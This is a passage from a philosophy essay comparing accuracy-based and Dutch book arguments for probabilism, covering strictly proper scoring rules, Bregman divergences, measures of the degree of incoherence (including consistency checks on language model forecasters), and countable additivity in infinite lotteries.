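Maher considers the absolute-value score a natural measure and compares it to averaging a student's marks. Joyce replies that what seems natural depends on the purpose. Archery targets, for example, use circles and so measure straight-line distance. His stronger reply is the example of the die. A person with credence 0 in every face is certain that each face will not come up, although one of them must. Norton objects in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities* that this interpretation of 0 already assumes that credences are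 probabilities. In the Dempster–Shafer theory of belief functions, a rival to probability theory, 0 can express ignorance. That is a fair point about Dempster–Shafer theory, but it isn't a successful defense of the absolute-value score, because someone who uses 0 to express ignorance isn't offering it as an estimate of a truth value. The person in Joyce's example also knows that the die is fair.

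### The general theorem and the case for strict propriety

By 2009 Joyce had conceded that his original conditions were stronger than he needed and not all well justified. Strict propriety offered a better basis. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved a theorem about the total score for credences in a finite list of propositions, when each credence is scored with a continuous, strictly proper rule.

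- If a set of credences is coherent, no alternative scores at least as well in every world.
- If a set of credences is incoherent, some coherent alternative scores strictly better in every world.

The theorem covers the Brier score and the version of the log score that assigns a penalty of −ln x to credence x in a truth and −ln(1 − x) to credence x in a falsehood. It also allows different scoring rules for different propositions.

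The proof follows the one for the Brier score but replaces squared distance with a measure of separation suited to the rule. Let s(1, x) be the penalty for credence x in a truth and s(0, x) the penalty for credence x in a falsehood. Define

φ(x) = −x s(1, x) − (1 − x) s(0, x),

which is minus the penalty that someone with credence x expects. Strict propriety guarantees that the graph of φ curves upwards, so it lies above all its tangent lines. Apart from a constant, the penalty for credence x in a proposition with truth value i is the height of the graph at i above the tangent line at x:

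φ(i) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(i − x).

For the Brier score, φ(x) = x² − x and this height is (i − x)². Adding the heights for all the propositions gives a quantity D(w, c), called a Bregman divergence. Unlike a distance, it can change when its two arguments swap places. But if v is the coherent point with the smallest D(v, c), then

D(w, c) ≥ D(w, v) + D(v, c)

for every world w, and v again does better than c everywhere.

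Later proofs drop the requirement that the scores be additive, but continuity is harder to drop. Pruss notes in *The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism* that strict propriety and additivity do not guarantee the result for discontinuous scores.

Joyce's argument that a measure of accuracy should be strictly proper starts from the claim that any coherent credences could be the right ones to have. A person might know that the credences match the objective chances and know nothing else relevant, as with the fair die. But under the absolute-value score, a person with credence 1/6 in each face would expect credences of 0 to be more accurate. Her credences would then give her a reason not to rely on them. Joyce compares her position to that of someone who believes "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". If no reasonable measure should put a rational person in this position,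 anyone with coherent credences must expect them to score better than any others, which is strict propriety.

He also proved a theorem that replaces strict propriety with a weaker premise, for propositions of which exactly one is true. The premise is the first half of the theorem of Predd and colleagues, that no coherent set of credences has an alternative that scores at least as well in every world. If penalties are also finite and continuous, and moving credences towards the truth always improves the score, then every incoherent set has a coherent alternative that scores better in every world, which is the second half of their theorem.

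Hájek objects to the argument from chances on the grounds that propositions about chances may not have chances, so credences in them might not match any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends the objection to mathematical and ethical propositions. The objection matters less if one measure of accuracy applies to all propositions. In that case, since a credence of 1/6 is sometimes right for a die roll and 0.5 for a coin toss, the measure must allow for those credences in any proposition.

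### Does strict propriety assume the conclusion?

The argument from chances supports only the claim that coherent credences are permissible. Norton objects that the theorem turns this permission into a ban on all other credences. He asks why a scoring rule should have to allow every coherent set of credences but no incoherent ones.

Norton shows how much depends on the measure by raising errors to powers other than 2. Suppose a person has the same credence in each face of a die, and the score adds up the errors raised to a power n greater than 1. The credence with the lowest penalty, whichever face comes up, is

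1 ÷ (1 + 5^(1/(n − 1))).

This is 1/6 if n = 2, but about 0.31 if n = 3 and about 0.04 if n = 1.5. Even n = 2.01 moves the best credence away from 1/6. This sensitivity doesn't appear in the forecaster's case, because with only two outcomes the best equal credence is 0.5 for every power above 1.

Still, the theorem also holds for some scores other than squared error. Cubed errors fail because the score applies the same formula to truths and falsehoods. A method Joyce describes makes the score strictly proper by keeping (1 − x)³ as the penalty for credence x in a truth and using (3x² − 2x³)/2 as the penalty for credence x in a falsehood. Norton's worry then becomes that the penalty for truths, once chosen, fixes the penalty for falsehoods up to a constant, so most pairs of penalties that look reasonable aren't strictly proper. He also argues that strictly proper scores are designed for people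 whose beliefs are assumed to be probabilities. They originated in meteorology as summaries of forecasting performance, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), and economists use them to elicit beliefs.

Norton also objects more generally that any proof of probabilism must have premises at least as strong as its conclusion. This is true of every valid argument, so it can't be a defect in itself. The accuracy argument's force depends on whether someone who isn't already committed to probabilism has good reason to accept strict propriety.

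Pruss imagines such a person, a non-probabilist who can also answer the betting argument and who values bets with the "level set integral", which Pruss introduced in *Avoiding Dutch Books despite inconsistent credences* (2021). The integral starts with the bet's lowest possible payoff. For each step up to the next possible payoff, it adds the size of the step multiplied by the credence that the bet will pay more than the lower amount. If the credences are coherent, the result is the ordinary expected value. The integral also gives sensible results for some incoherent credences, provided that tautologies get 1, contradictions get 0, and no proposition gets more credence than something it entails.

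The forecaster can meet these conditions, although the gambler can't. A contract that pays 1 if it rains is worth 0.6 to the forecaster, and so is a contract that pays 1 if it doesn't. But the two together always pay 1, so under the integral the pair is worth 1. After buying one contract for 0.6, the forecaster will refuse the other at the same price, because paying 1.2 for both would guarantee a loss of 0.2. The non-probabilist therefore rejects the package principle and has a worked-out rule to replace it.

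Pruss (2020), in *A problem for Level Set Integrals*, found that the rule can still lead to a needlessly bad result over several choices. An agent with credence 1/4 in heads, 1/4 in tails and 1 in "heads or tails" prefers a certain $1 to a bet that pays $3 on heads, which it values at $0.75. If it must then choose between another certain $1 and a bet that pays $3 on tails, it takes the dollar again. It ends up with $2, although the two bets together would have paid $3 whatever happened. An agent that considered both choices in advance could avoid this. A commenter on a 2019 blog post by Pruss suggested that people who know their credences are inconsistent might do better to reconcile them than to calculate with them.

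Pruss's case against the accuracy argument doesn't require the non-probabilist to be right. Suppose the non-probabilist agrees with Joyce that nobody with permissible credences should expect other credences to be more accurate. If they consider credences of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation permissible, they'll apply this principle to those credences too. But if 0.5 and 0.5 score better in every world, the level set integral also gives them higher expected accuracy, which violates the principle. No measure of accuracy can satisfy both the extended principle and the conditions of the dominance theorem. The non-probabilist will therefore reject strict propriety or continuity, or conclude that no scoring rule measures accuracy properly. Pruss shows that some measures satisfy the extended principle, and concludes that accuracy arguments provide some evidence for probabilism, but not much.

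The non-probabilist can also deny that all coherent credences are permissible. Some philosophers think it is irrational to give an open possibility a credence of 0. If at least one coherent set is impermissible, Pruss can construct a measure that leaves incoherent credences undominated, even though each permissible coherent set has the best expected score when calculated from its own credences. The measure gives all incoherent credences the score of the impermissible set. The theorem therefore needs strict propriety to hold for every coherent set. But Pruss's measure is a poor measure of accuracy, because it gives slightly incoherent credences the same score as wildly incoherent ones.

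Joyce still has an advantage in this dispute. Known chances can make 1/6 the right credence, but it is hard to describe evidence that would make it right to have credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a case in which a mischievous god tells someone that an incoherent set of credences is the only rational response to their evidence. Replying that the god must be lying because incoherent credences are irrational would beg the question. But the god only asserts that the credences are rational, whereas the fact that a die is fair supports a credence of 1/6 without any claim about rationality. The accuracy argument therefore gives an undecided person some reason to accept probabilism, even if a determined non-probabilist can consistently reject it.

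### When scores disagree

Aaron Bronfman raises an objection that applies even if we accept strict propriety. The theorem guarantees a more accurate coherent alternative to any incoherent credences under each strictly proper score, but the alternative may differ from score to score.

The forecaster doesn't have this problem. By strict propriety, someone with credence 0.5 expects a lower penalty from 0.5 than from 0.6. So 0.5 and 0.5 beat 0.6 and 0.6 in both worlds under any strictly proper score that treats the two propositions alike. But Pettigrew describes a less symmetrical case, a man called Phil who has credence 0.9 in a proposition and 0.2 in its negation. Under the log score, the coherent credences that beat Phil's in both worlds have a credence in the proposition between about 0.849 and 0.859. The spherical score is also strictly proper. Its penalty for credence x is 1 − x/√(x² +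 (1 − x)²) if the proposition is true and 1 − (1 − x)/√(x² + (1 − x)²) if it is false. Under this score, the range is about 0.839 to 0.848. The ranges don't overlap, so no coherent credences beat Phil's in both worlds under both scores.

Pettigrew argues that this defeats the argument on any plausible account of what makes a measure legitimate. If there is one correct measure but nobody can know which, Phil must consider four possibilities, one for each combination of truth value and measure, and no alternative is better in all four. If the idea of accuracy is too vague to single out one measure, one set of credences is more accurate than another only if it scores better on every legitimate measure, and no alternative is more accurate than Phil's credences in both worlds. If each person may choose a measure, the argument works for anyone who has chosen, but Pettigrew sees no reason why people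 should have to choose.

His solution is to allow only the Brier score, which he singles out by requiring the divergence between two sets of credences to be the same in both directions. Reinhard Selten had defended a similar condition as fair, arguing that if one of two theories is right, the wrong one should count as equally far from the truth whichever it is. Norton replies that the symmetry of ordinary distance is no reason to require symmetry here, because one of the two distributions is the truth and the other is an estimate of it. Another drawback is that the condition excludes the log score and nearly every other strictly proper score, although they all meet the requirement that Joyce's argument from chances supports.

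Joyce instead thinks the objection fails as long as one measure is correct in each context, even if nobody knows which. Phil would then know that some coherent credences are more accurate than his own in every world, although he couldn't identify them. Pettigrew suspects that this would be enough to make Phil irrational if, as Joyce holds, credences that are more accurate in every world are also better supported by any consistent evidence. This seems right, since a person can know that their beliefs are flawed without knowing how to fix them. But if no single measure is correct, Phil doesn't know that better credences exist, and the accuracy argument against him needs something like Pettigrew's restriction to the Brier score.

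## How the two theorems are related and how each measures degrees of incoherence

De Finetti proposed both tests of coherence, as Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane recount in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*. A set of credences fails the betting test if some combination of bets at prices matching the credences loses money in every world. It fails the scoring test if some other set of credences has a lower squared-error penalty in every world. For finitely many propositions, both tests reject every incoherent set of credences and no coherent one.

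### Turning bets into scores

There is also a direct proof that the tests agree, which doesn't mention probabilities at all. Let c be an agent's credences and d any alternative. Suppose the agent takes bets with stakes 2(c − d) at its own prices. A little algebra shows that its loss in world w is

−2(c − d) · (w − c) = (|w − c|² − |w − d|²) + |c − d|².

The bracket on the right is the improvement in Brier score from switching to d, so if d scores better in every world, the bets lose money in every world. For the forecaster at (0.6, 0.6) and the alternative (0.5, 0.5), the stake on each proposition is 0.2. The forecaster pays 0.24 and collects 0.2. The loss of 0.04 is the 0.02 improvement in Brier score plus the 0.02 squared distance between the two points.

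The same equation also turns a Dutch book into a better set of credences. Suppose bets with stakes s lose at least L in every world. Shrink all the stakes to a fraction t of their size and let d = c − ts/2. The loss is now at least tL, while the squared distance from c to d is t²|s|²/4. When t is small enough, tL is larger, so the bracket must be positive and d scores better than c in every world. (If the step pushes a credence below 0 or above 1, moving it back to the limit only improves the score.)

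According to Schervish and colleagues, an agent fails the betting test if it would always have done better by not betting, and fails the scoring test if it would always have done better with other credences. An incoherent agent can refuse to bet, but its credences still receive a score.

De Finetti himself worried that people could gain in the betting test by announcing prices that differ from their credences. Suppose a forecaster with credence 0.6 in rain knows that the opponent is nearly certain of rain. The forecaster can expect to profit by announcing a price of 0.85 and selling the bet to the opponent, so the price no longer reveals the credence. The Brier score involves no opponent, and the forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by announcing 0.6.

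The two tests also agree for many scores other than squared error. Predd and colleagues proved this for continuous, strictly proper scores, and Schervish and colleagues extended the result to some scores with jumps. When a score has jumps, an incoherent set of credences may have no coherent alternative that does at least as well in every world. But a lottery over several sets of credences can still have a better average score in every world, if the penalties don't jump at credence 1 in a truth or credence 0 in a falsehood. The tests can disagree when there are infinitely many propositions, as *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) shows.

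### Scores as average losses from decisions

Accuracy and betting are linked by more than this agreement. Mark Schervish proved in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989) that a proper score is a weighted average of the losses from yes-or-no decisions.

In *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, Levinstein (2017) explains the result with Alice, who is deciding whether to take an umbrella. If she takes it, she loses 1 unit of utility if it rains and 2 if it doesn't. If she leaves it at home, she loses 4 if it rains and nothing otherwise. She loses at least 1 in the rain whatever she does, so the wrong choice loses her an extra 3 if it rains and an extra 2 if it stays dry. With credence x in rain, her expected extra loss is 3x if she leaves the umbrella and 2(1 − x) if she takes it, so she takes it when x is above 0.4.

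Her choice is equivalent to deciding whether to buy five contracts on rain at 0.4 each. She loses 2 if she buys and it stays dry, and misses a profit of 3 if she declines and it rains. Any yes-or-no decision that depends on one proposition has the same structure, with some price q and some number of contracts. Buying a contract on a false proposition loses q, and declining a contract on a true one forgoes 1 − q.

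Alice doesn't know in advance which decisions she will face. Let m(q) be the weight she gives to decisions at price q, which combines how likely they are with how much is at stake. If her credence is x, she buys at prices below x and declines at prices above it. Her average losses are therefore

s(1, x) = ∫ₓ¹ (1 − q) m(q) dq if the proposition is true, and

s(0, x) = ∫₀ˣ q m(q) dq if it is false.

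Schervish's theorem is that these two penalties always form a proper score, and a strictly proper one if Alice gives some weight to every range of prices. Conversely, every strictly proper score has this form for some choice of weights, apart from a few technical exceptions.

The Brier score is the case in which every price has the same weight. Suppose someone with credence 0.6 in rain is offered a contract that pays 1 if it rains, at a price drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They buy if the price is below 0.6. If it stays dry, buying was a mistake, and the average loss over all possible prices is 0.18. If it rains, refusing was a mistake, and the average missed profit over all possible prices is 0.08. These are half the Brier penalties of 0.36 and 0.16, so doubling the stakes gives the Brier score.

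This also explains why such scores are proper. If Alice's credence is p but she decides as if it were x, her choices change only at prices between p and x. She expects each changed choice to lose her the difference between the price and p. With a weight of 2 at every price, these expected losses add up to (x − p)², the same excess penalty as under the Brier score earlier.

Absolute error can't be represented this way, because the weights would have to be 1/(1 − q) if it rains and 1/q if it doesn't. The offers Alice should have expected would then depend on whether it rains.

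Other strictly proper scores correspond to other expectations about decisions. The log score gives price q a weight of 1/(q(1 − q)), which is 4 at a price of 0.5 and about 101 at 0.01. The spherical score gives it a weight of 1/(2q² − 2q + 1)^(3/2), which is about 2.8 at 0.5 and falls to 1 at prices of 0 and 1.

Levinstein suggests that something like the log score suits beliefs about whether one's house will burn down, because a credence of 0.01 justifies much more insurance than a credence of 0.0001. The fit is imperfect, since no practical decision is likely to depend on the difference between one in a million and one in ten million. The spherical score suits beliefs about rain if they guide decisions, such as whether to cancel a picnic, that depend on whether rain is more likely than not.

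Levinstein's view offers a reply to Bronfman's objection that different scores favour different alternatives. Pettigrew saw no reason why Phil, whose credences are 0.9 in a proposition and 0.2 in its negation, should have to choose one score. For Levinstein, the decisions Phil expects to face determine the score. But Phil then needs fairly definite expectations about those decisions and their stakes, and the resulting score will usually differ from one proposition to another.

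### Is the accuracy argument still non-pragmatic?

Joyce intended the accuracy argument not to depend on practical considerations. Levinstein instead assumes that credences have value only because they help people make decisions, and treats a score as a summary of how badly an agent's decisions are likely to turn out. He doesn't claim that this refutes the purely epistemic view, but he thinks it explains why a measure of inaccuracy should be strictly proper and which measure a particular person should use, both of which defenders of that view have found hard to explain.

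Levinstein's account can't replace the betting argument. He assumes that Alice's credences are coherent, since she would otherwise be open to a Dutch book.

*Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* (Konek 2022) describes an argument by Pettigrew that doesn't need this assumption. The argument applies the dominance theorem to average losses from decisions. Suppose the forecaster with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain is offered one contract on each, both at random prices. Compared with perfect choices, the forecaster loses 0.26 on average, whether or not it rains. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5, the average loss would be 0.25.

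This argument avoids one weakness of the Dutch book, because it needs no bettor looking for incoherent people to exploit. But its guarantee is weaker, since it holds in every state of the weather but only on average over prices. If the contract on rain is priced at 0.55, the other is priced at 0.9 and it rains, the incoherent forecaster makes a profit of 0.45 while the coherent one buys nothing. The calculation also assumes that the prices are unrelated to the weather, which would be false if someone with a better forecast set them.

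It is also unclear which decisions an incoherent agent would make. In Konek's example, Joshua has credence 0.2 that a coin will land heads and 0.2 that it won't. He must choose between two options. The first pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, and the second pays −1 on heads and 6 on tails. The second is better if the probability of heads is below 1/3, so Joshua's credence in heads favours the second option, but his credence in tails favours the first.

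Konek evaluates the choice that each credence supports and adds the results. This is a reasonable way to grade the credences, but Joshua makes only one choice, so the total doesn't measure what happens to him. The sum plays a role similar to that of the package principle in the betting argument, and someone who thinks incoherent credences guide action only in combination could reject adding the results this way.

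The dominance theorem can hold for a measure that has no interpretation in terms of decisions, which also favours Joyce. One such measure is the straight-line distance between credences and truth values, without squaring. Levinstein points out that, by this measure, someone with credences of 0.9 and 0.1 in a proposition and its negation would expect credences of 1 and 0 to be closer to the truth than their own. The measure is therefore not a proper score, so it isn't an average of decision losses under any weights. But in each world it ranks sets of credences in the same order as the Brier score, so every incoherent set still has a coherent alternative that is closer to the truth in every world.

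So the accuracy argument need not be pragmatic. Someone who already thinks that credences should be close to the truth, as measured by straight-line distance, can use it without mentioning decisions. Straight-line distance is not strictly proper, but they can rely on the weaker premise of Joyce's 2009 theorem, that no coherent credences have an alternative that scores at least as well in every world. Straight-line distance satisfies this premise, but absolute error does not. Levinstein's account gives a clear reason for strict propriety, but only to someone who accepts that the value of credences is practical.

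### How incoherent is a set of credences?

Both theorems sort credences into coherent and incoherent, but a forecaster whose credences in rain and no rain sum to 1.01 seems much less incoherent than one whose credences sum to 1.9. The betting theorem suggests measuring the degree of incoherence by how much money a bettor could be sure to win from the forecaster, and the accuracy theorem suggests measuring it by how much accuracy the forecaster could be sure to gain. Neither measure requires knowing what happened.

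Doubling the stakes of a Dutch book doubles the profit, so a measure based on profit has to limit the stakes. Andrews and Sarkar limit the sum of the stakes' absolute values to 1. They define the arbitrage profit as the largest profit a bettor can guarantee within that limit. For the forecaster at (0.6, 0.6), it is 0.1. The bettor sells the forecaster half a contract on each proposition, collects 0.6 and pays out 0.5.

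The arbitrage profit also measures how far the agent's credences are from coherence. It equals the distance from them to the nearest coherent credences, where distance is the largest difference on any one proposition. For example, the nearest coherent credences to (0.6, 0.6) are (0.5, 0.5), which differ by 0.1 on each proposition.

The easy half of the proof starts with coherent credences v that differ from the agent's credences c by at most δ on every proposition. Someone with credences v would expect bets with stakes b to earn the bettor b · (v − c), which is at most δ because the stakes total at most 1. The bettor can't guarantee more than this person expects, so the arbitrage profit is at most δ.

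For the other half, Andrews and Sarkar use the minimax theorem from game theory. The argument has three steps.

1. The bettor's profit in world w is b · (w − c). Coherent credences are weighted averages of worlds, so the lowest profit over all worlds equals the lowest value of b · (v − c) over all coherent v. The arbitrage profit is therefore the result of a game in which the bettor first chooses b to make b · (v − c) large, and an opponent then chooses v to make it small.
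2. The expression is linear in b when v is fixed and linear in v when b is fixed, and both players choose from closed, bounded and convex sets. Under these conditions the minimax theorem says that the order of play makes no difference to the result.
3. If the opponent chooses v first, the bettor should put the entire stake on the proposition with the largest difference between v and c. The profit is then that difference, and the opponent chooses v to make it as small as possible.

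In an example from Andrews and Sarkar, a language model forecasting a stock return gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two ranges that don't overlap and 0.8167 to the two combined. These probabilities violate the addition rule by 0.0334. Three bets of one third each earn a guaranteed profit of about 0.011, and changing each probability by about 0.011 would make them coherent.

The arbitrage profit depends on the largest difference, so it doesn't reflect how many mistakes an agent makes. A forecaster who gives 0.6 to each of ten logically unrelated claims, and 0.6 to each of their negations, has the same arbitrage profit of 0.1 as someone who does this for one claim. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, prefer to limit each stake to 1 instead of limiting the total. The largest sure loss then equals the smallest possible sum of the differences from coherent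 credences, which is 0.2 for one such pair and 2 for ten.

The natural accuracy measure of incoherence is the largest improvement in score that some alternative guarantees. For the Brier score, this is the squared distance from c to the closest coherent point v, which is 0.02 for the forecaster. The proof of the dominance theorem showed that moving to v guarantees at least this much improvement. No alternative can guarantee more. Someone with credences v expects v to improve on c by exactly the squared distance, so an alternative that improved on c by more than that in every world would have a better expected score than v, which strict propriety rules out. The same reasoning works for other continuous, strictly proper scores, with the score's own Bregman divergence in place of squared distance.

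*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses a measure of incoherence based on both betting and accuracy. The measure is the largest profit a trader can guarantee when the forecaster's probabilities are the opening prices of a logarithmic market maker, an automated dealer whose prices traders can change. A trader who moves the price of a claim from c to p receives ln p − ln c if the claim is true and ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − c) if it is false. If the amount is negative, the trader pays the dealer.

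These payments equal the differences between the log scores of c and p, so a guaranteed profit for the trader is a guaranteed gain in log score for a forecaster who adopts the trader's prices. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes the measure as the improvement in log score that an adversary trying to correct the forecasts could guarantee. The measure needs no limit on stakes, because moving a price too far exposes the trader to a loss.

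For a claim and its negation, the measure has a simple formula. Let the forecaster's credences be a and b, and let the trader move the prices to p and 1 − p. The trader gains 2 ln p − ln(a(1 − b)) if the claim is true and 2 ln(1 − p) − ln((1 − a)b) if it is false. Raising p increases one gain and reduces the other, so the best guarantee comes from making them equal. The result is

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

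For credences of 0.6 and 0.6 this is about 0.041. The measures use different units, so what matters is how they rank different credences.

| Credences in a claim and its negation | Arbitrage profit per unit of stake | Guaranteed gain in Brier score | Guaranteed gain in log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.041 |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.057 |

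The pairs 0.5 and 0.6 and 0.89 and 0.01 have sums that differ from 1 by 0.1, so they have the same arbitrage profit and Brier gain. But 0.89 and 0.01 is more than five times as incoherent as 0.5 and 0.6 on the log measure. It is also more incoherent on that measure than 0.6 and 0.6, whose sum differs from 1 by 0.2.

Schervish's weights explain the difference. A credence of 0.01 in the negation supports the same decisions as a credence of 0.99 in the claim. The credences of 0.89 and 0.01 therefore support conflicting decisions at prices between 0.89 and 0.99, and the credences of 0.5 and 0.6 do so at prices between 0.4 and 0.5. Only the weights within these ranges affect the guaranteed gain. The Brier score gives every price the same weight, so the two ranges count equally because they have the same width. The log score's weight stays close to 4 between 0.4 and 0.5 but rises from about 10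 to 101 between 0.89 and 0.99.

Paleka and colleagues find it counterintuitive, in many applications, to treat the two pairs as equally incoherent. They propose a measure based on sampling error that supports this view. It compares the forecaster with someone who simulates the future many times and reports how often each event occurs. With 100 simulations, the standard deviation of the reported frequency is about 5 percentage points when the probability is near 0.5 and about 2.4 points when it is near 0.06. The same discrepancy is therefore harder to attribute to chance when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

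Still, the log measure isn't always the better choice. It gives infinite incoherence to someone with credence 0 in both a claim and its negation, though the arbitrage profit from betting against them is 0.5. The difference between 1% and 11% may also matter a lot to an insurer, but it makes no difference to someone who will take an umbrella only if rain is more likely than not.

### Does becoming less incoherent help?

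Few people can make all their credences coherent, so it matters whether partial improvement is worthwhile. De Bona and Staffel's strategy is to identify a benefit of coherent credences, then find a measure of distance from coherence on which getting closer brings more of that benefit. Staffel's book *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) applies this strategy to both the betting and accuracy arguments. Konek reports that she argued any incoherent agent can move towards coherence in a way that both guarantees greater accuracy and reduces the possible Dutch book loss.

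The move is a step along the straight line from the agent's credences c towards v, the closest coherent point as measured by the chosen score's divergence. Staffel assumes that the score is convex, which means that the penalty at any point between two sets of credences is no greater than the corresponding weighted average of their penalties. Since v has a lower penalty than c in every world, so does every point on the way to v.

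The possible Dutch book loss also shrinks. Suppose the agent moves a fraction λ of the way from c to v. Let u be the coherent credences that determine the arbitrage profit at c. Moving u the same fraction of the way to v gives another coherent point, which differs from the agent's new credences by 1 − λ times as much as u differs from c. The new arbitrage profit is therefore at most 1 − λ times the old one. When the forecaster moves halfway, from (0.6, 0.6) to (0.55, 0.55), the Brier penalty falls from 0.52 to 0.505 in both worlds and the arbitrage profit falls from 0.1 to 0.05.

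Coherent credences can still be far from the truth, like near-certainty of rain in a desert, so less incoherent credences are not always more accurate. Measures of incoherence capture only the part of the penalty that the agent could have avoided without knowing anything about the weather.

An agent with evidence often has a better option than the guaranteed improvement. Suppose Joshua, whose credence is 0.2 in both heads and tails, knows that the coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads. The closest coherent point is (0.5, 0.5), but the credences that fit his evidence are (0.2, 0.8). Moving halfway to either point cuts his arbitrage profit from 0.3 to 0.15. If he moves towards (0.5, 0.5), his Brier penalty falls from 0.68 to 0.545 however the coin lands. If he moves towards (0.2, 0.8), it rises to 0.89 on heads and falls to 0.29 on tails. His expected penalty is then 0.41, which is lower than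 0.545, so he should move towards (0.2, 0.8) even though improvement isn't guaranteed.

Konek concludes that the size of the possible Dutch book loss is a poor measure of how useful credences are. Conspiracy theorists and excellent forecasters can both be coherent, but the forecasters' credences lead to better decisions. Similarly, if the chance of heads is 0.2, credences of 0.2 in heads and 0.794 in tails permit a small Dutch book, while credences of 0.5 in each do not. Yet judged by the known chances, the first pair is at least as good a guide as the second in every yes-or-no decision about the coin. This criticism seems right, although it applies equally to the guaranteed gain in accuracy, which is also zero for every coherent set of credences. Babic adds that Bayesian updating can make an incoherent agent more or less coherent depending on the data it observes.

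Konek proposes measuring practical value by average losses from decisions. By Schervish's theorem, this average is a strictly proper score. A single step can guarantee improvement in both this score and the score that measures accuracy only if the two scores are the same or similar enough. The Brier score is similar enough to both the log score and the spherical score, but the log and spherical scores are too different from each other.

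Phil's credences of 0.9 in a proposition and 0.2 in its negation show why. They sum to 1.1, so he needs to lower at least one of them. For a small step to guarantee a better log score, he must lower the first credence by between 0.5 and about 1.1 times as much as the second. For the spherical score, he must lower it by between about 1.2 and 2.6 times as much. These ranges don't overlap, so if Phil measures his accuracy by one of these scores and the quality of his decisions by the other, no small step is guaranteed to improve both.

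## Where the verdicts differ: infinitely many propositions and interval-valued beliefs

The betting and accuracy arguments can lead to different conclusions when an agent has opinions about infinitely many propositions, or when its belief in a proposition is a range, such as 0.4 to 0.6, instead of one number.

### A lottery over all the whole numbers

Suppose a lottery draws one positive whole number, with no upper limit, and a player thinks every number is equally likely. If the player had the same positive credence in each number, those credences would add up to more than 1 over enough numbers. The player therefore has credence 0 that any given number will be drawn, and credence 1 that some number will be.

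For any finite list of tickets, these credences are coherent, because they match a probability distribution on which some other ticket is certain to win. But they violate countable additivity. Under this rule, if no two propositions in an infinite list numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on can be true together, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities. The player's credences in the tickets sum to 0, not 1. According to *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023), de Finetti and Leonard Savage thought that rationality requires additivity only for finite lists.

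The player prices a contract on any ticket at zero. A player who sells a million of these contracts still breaks even if another ticket wins, so no finite set of bets is a Dutch book. But if the player sells a contract on every ticket, exactly one pays out, and the player loses 1 whichever ticket wins. *Dominating countably many forecasts* traces this observation to de Finetti.

The summed Brier score gives a different result. The player's penalty over all the tickets is 1, whichever wins. Suppose a rival has credence qᵢ in ticket i. If ticket k wins, the rival's penalty is

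1 − 2qₖ + D, where D = q₁² + q₂² + q₃² + …

The rival does better only if qₖ is greater than D/2. To do better in every world, it would need a credence above D/2 in every ticket, which would make D infinite, so no rival dominates the player's credences. For example, a rival with credence 0.01 in each of the first hundred tickets has a penalty of 0.99 if one of them wins and 1.01 otherwise.

With finitely many propositions, moving each credence in proportion to the stake on it can always turn a Dutch book into better credences. Here the stakes are the same on every ticket, so this method gives every ticket the same positive credence, and the penalty is infinite. Smaller stakes don't fix this. If the player sells half a contract on ticket 1, a quarter on ticket 2 and so on, they lose something whichever ticket wins, but the loss approaches zero as the winning ticket's number rises. The matching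 change in credences adds a fixed amount to the penalty, which outweighs the benefit when a high-numbered ticket wins.

The accuracy result also depends on how the score weights the tickets. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane show that the player's credences remain undominated under any weights that have an upper limit. Without a limit, they can be dominated. For example, if the score multiplies the penalty for ticket i by 2ⁱ, the player's penalty is 2ᵏ when ticket k wins. Credences of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on have a penalty of 2ᵏ − 1, which is 1 lower in every world. But these weights are hard to defend, since they make an error about ticket 20 about half a million times as important as the same error about ticket 1.

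The betting result depends on allowing infinitely many bets at once. The player doesn't need infinite wealth, because only one contract pays out. But the Dutch book assumes the package principle, that a set of sales is worth the sum of what each sale is worth. The player can accept this principle for finite sets of bets but reject it for infinite ones, and refuse to give away contracts on all the tickets because together they are worth 1. The infinite version of the principle is so close to countable additivity itself that the Dutch book gives little independent reason to accept either.

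### Bets that depend on the number drawn

Lester Dubins gave an example of a related set of beliefs that both arguments count against. In one description of it, a fair coin determines how a machine picks a number. After heads, the machine picks 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. After tails, it runs the infinite lottery. The agent has credence 0.5 in heads. But each number has a positive probability after heads and probability 0 after tails, so the agent's credence in heads is 1 conditional on any particular number.

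For each number, a bettor sells the agent a contract on heads for 1. The contract takes effect only if the machine picks that number, so exactly one takes effect. The bettor also buys an ordinary contract on heads from the agent for 0.5. The payoffs of the two active contracts cancel, and the agent loses the 0.5 difference in price.

The verdict is the same under the Brier score. If the score counts both the unconditional credence and the credence conditional on the number drawn, the agent's penalty is 0.25 after heads and 1.25 after tails. A rival with credence 0.75 in heads, both unconditionally and given each number, has penalties of 0.125 and 1.125.

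The problem is that the agent's credence in heads lies outside the range of its conditional credences. Statisticians call this a failure of conglomerability. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) states David Heath and William Sudderth's theorem that any such failure allows a Dutch book with countably many bets. *Dominating countably many forecasts* proves a matching result for scores if the scoring rules for different conditional credences are similar enough. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane, who wrote that paper, had shown in 1984 that every probability that is finitely but not countably additive fails conglomerability for some countable set of alternatives.

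This is a better case for countable additivity than the lottery book, because in every outcome only two bets take effect and only two credences are scored. But it applies only to agents who have the relevant conditional credences, and someone who wants to allow a fair infinite lottery may prefer to give up conglomerability.

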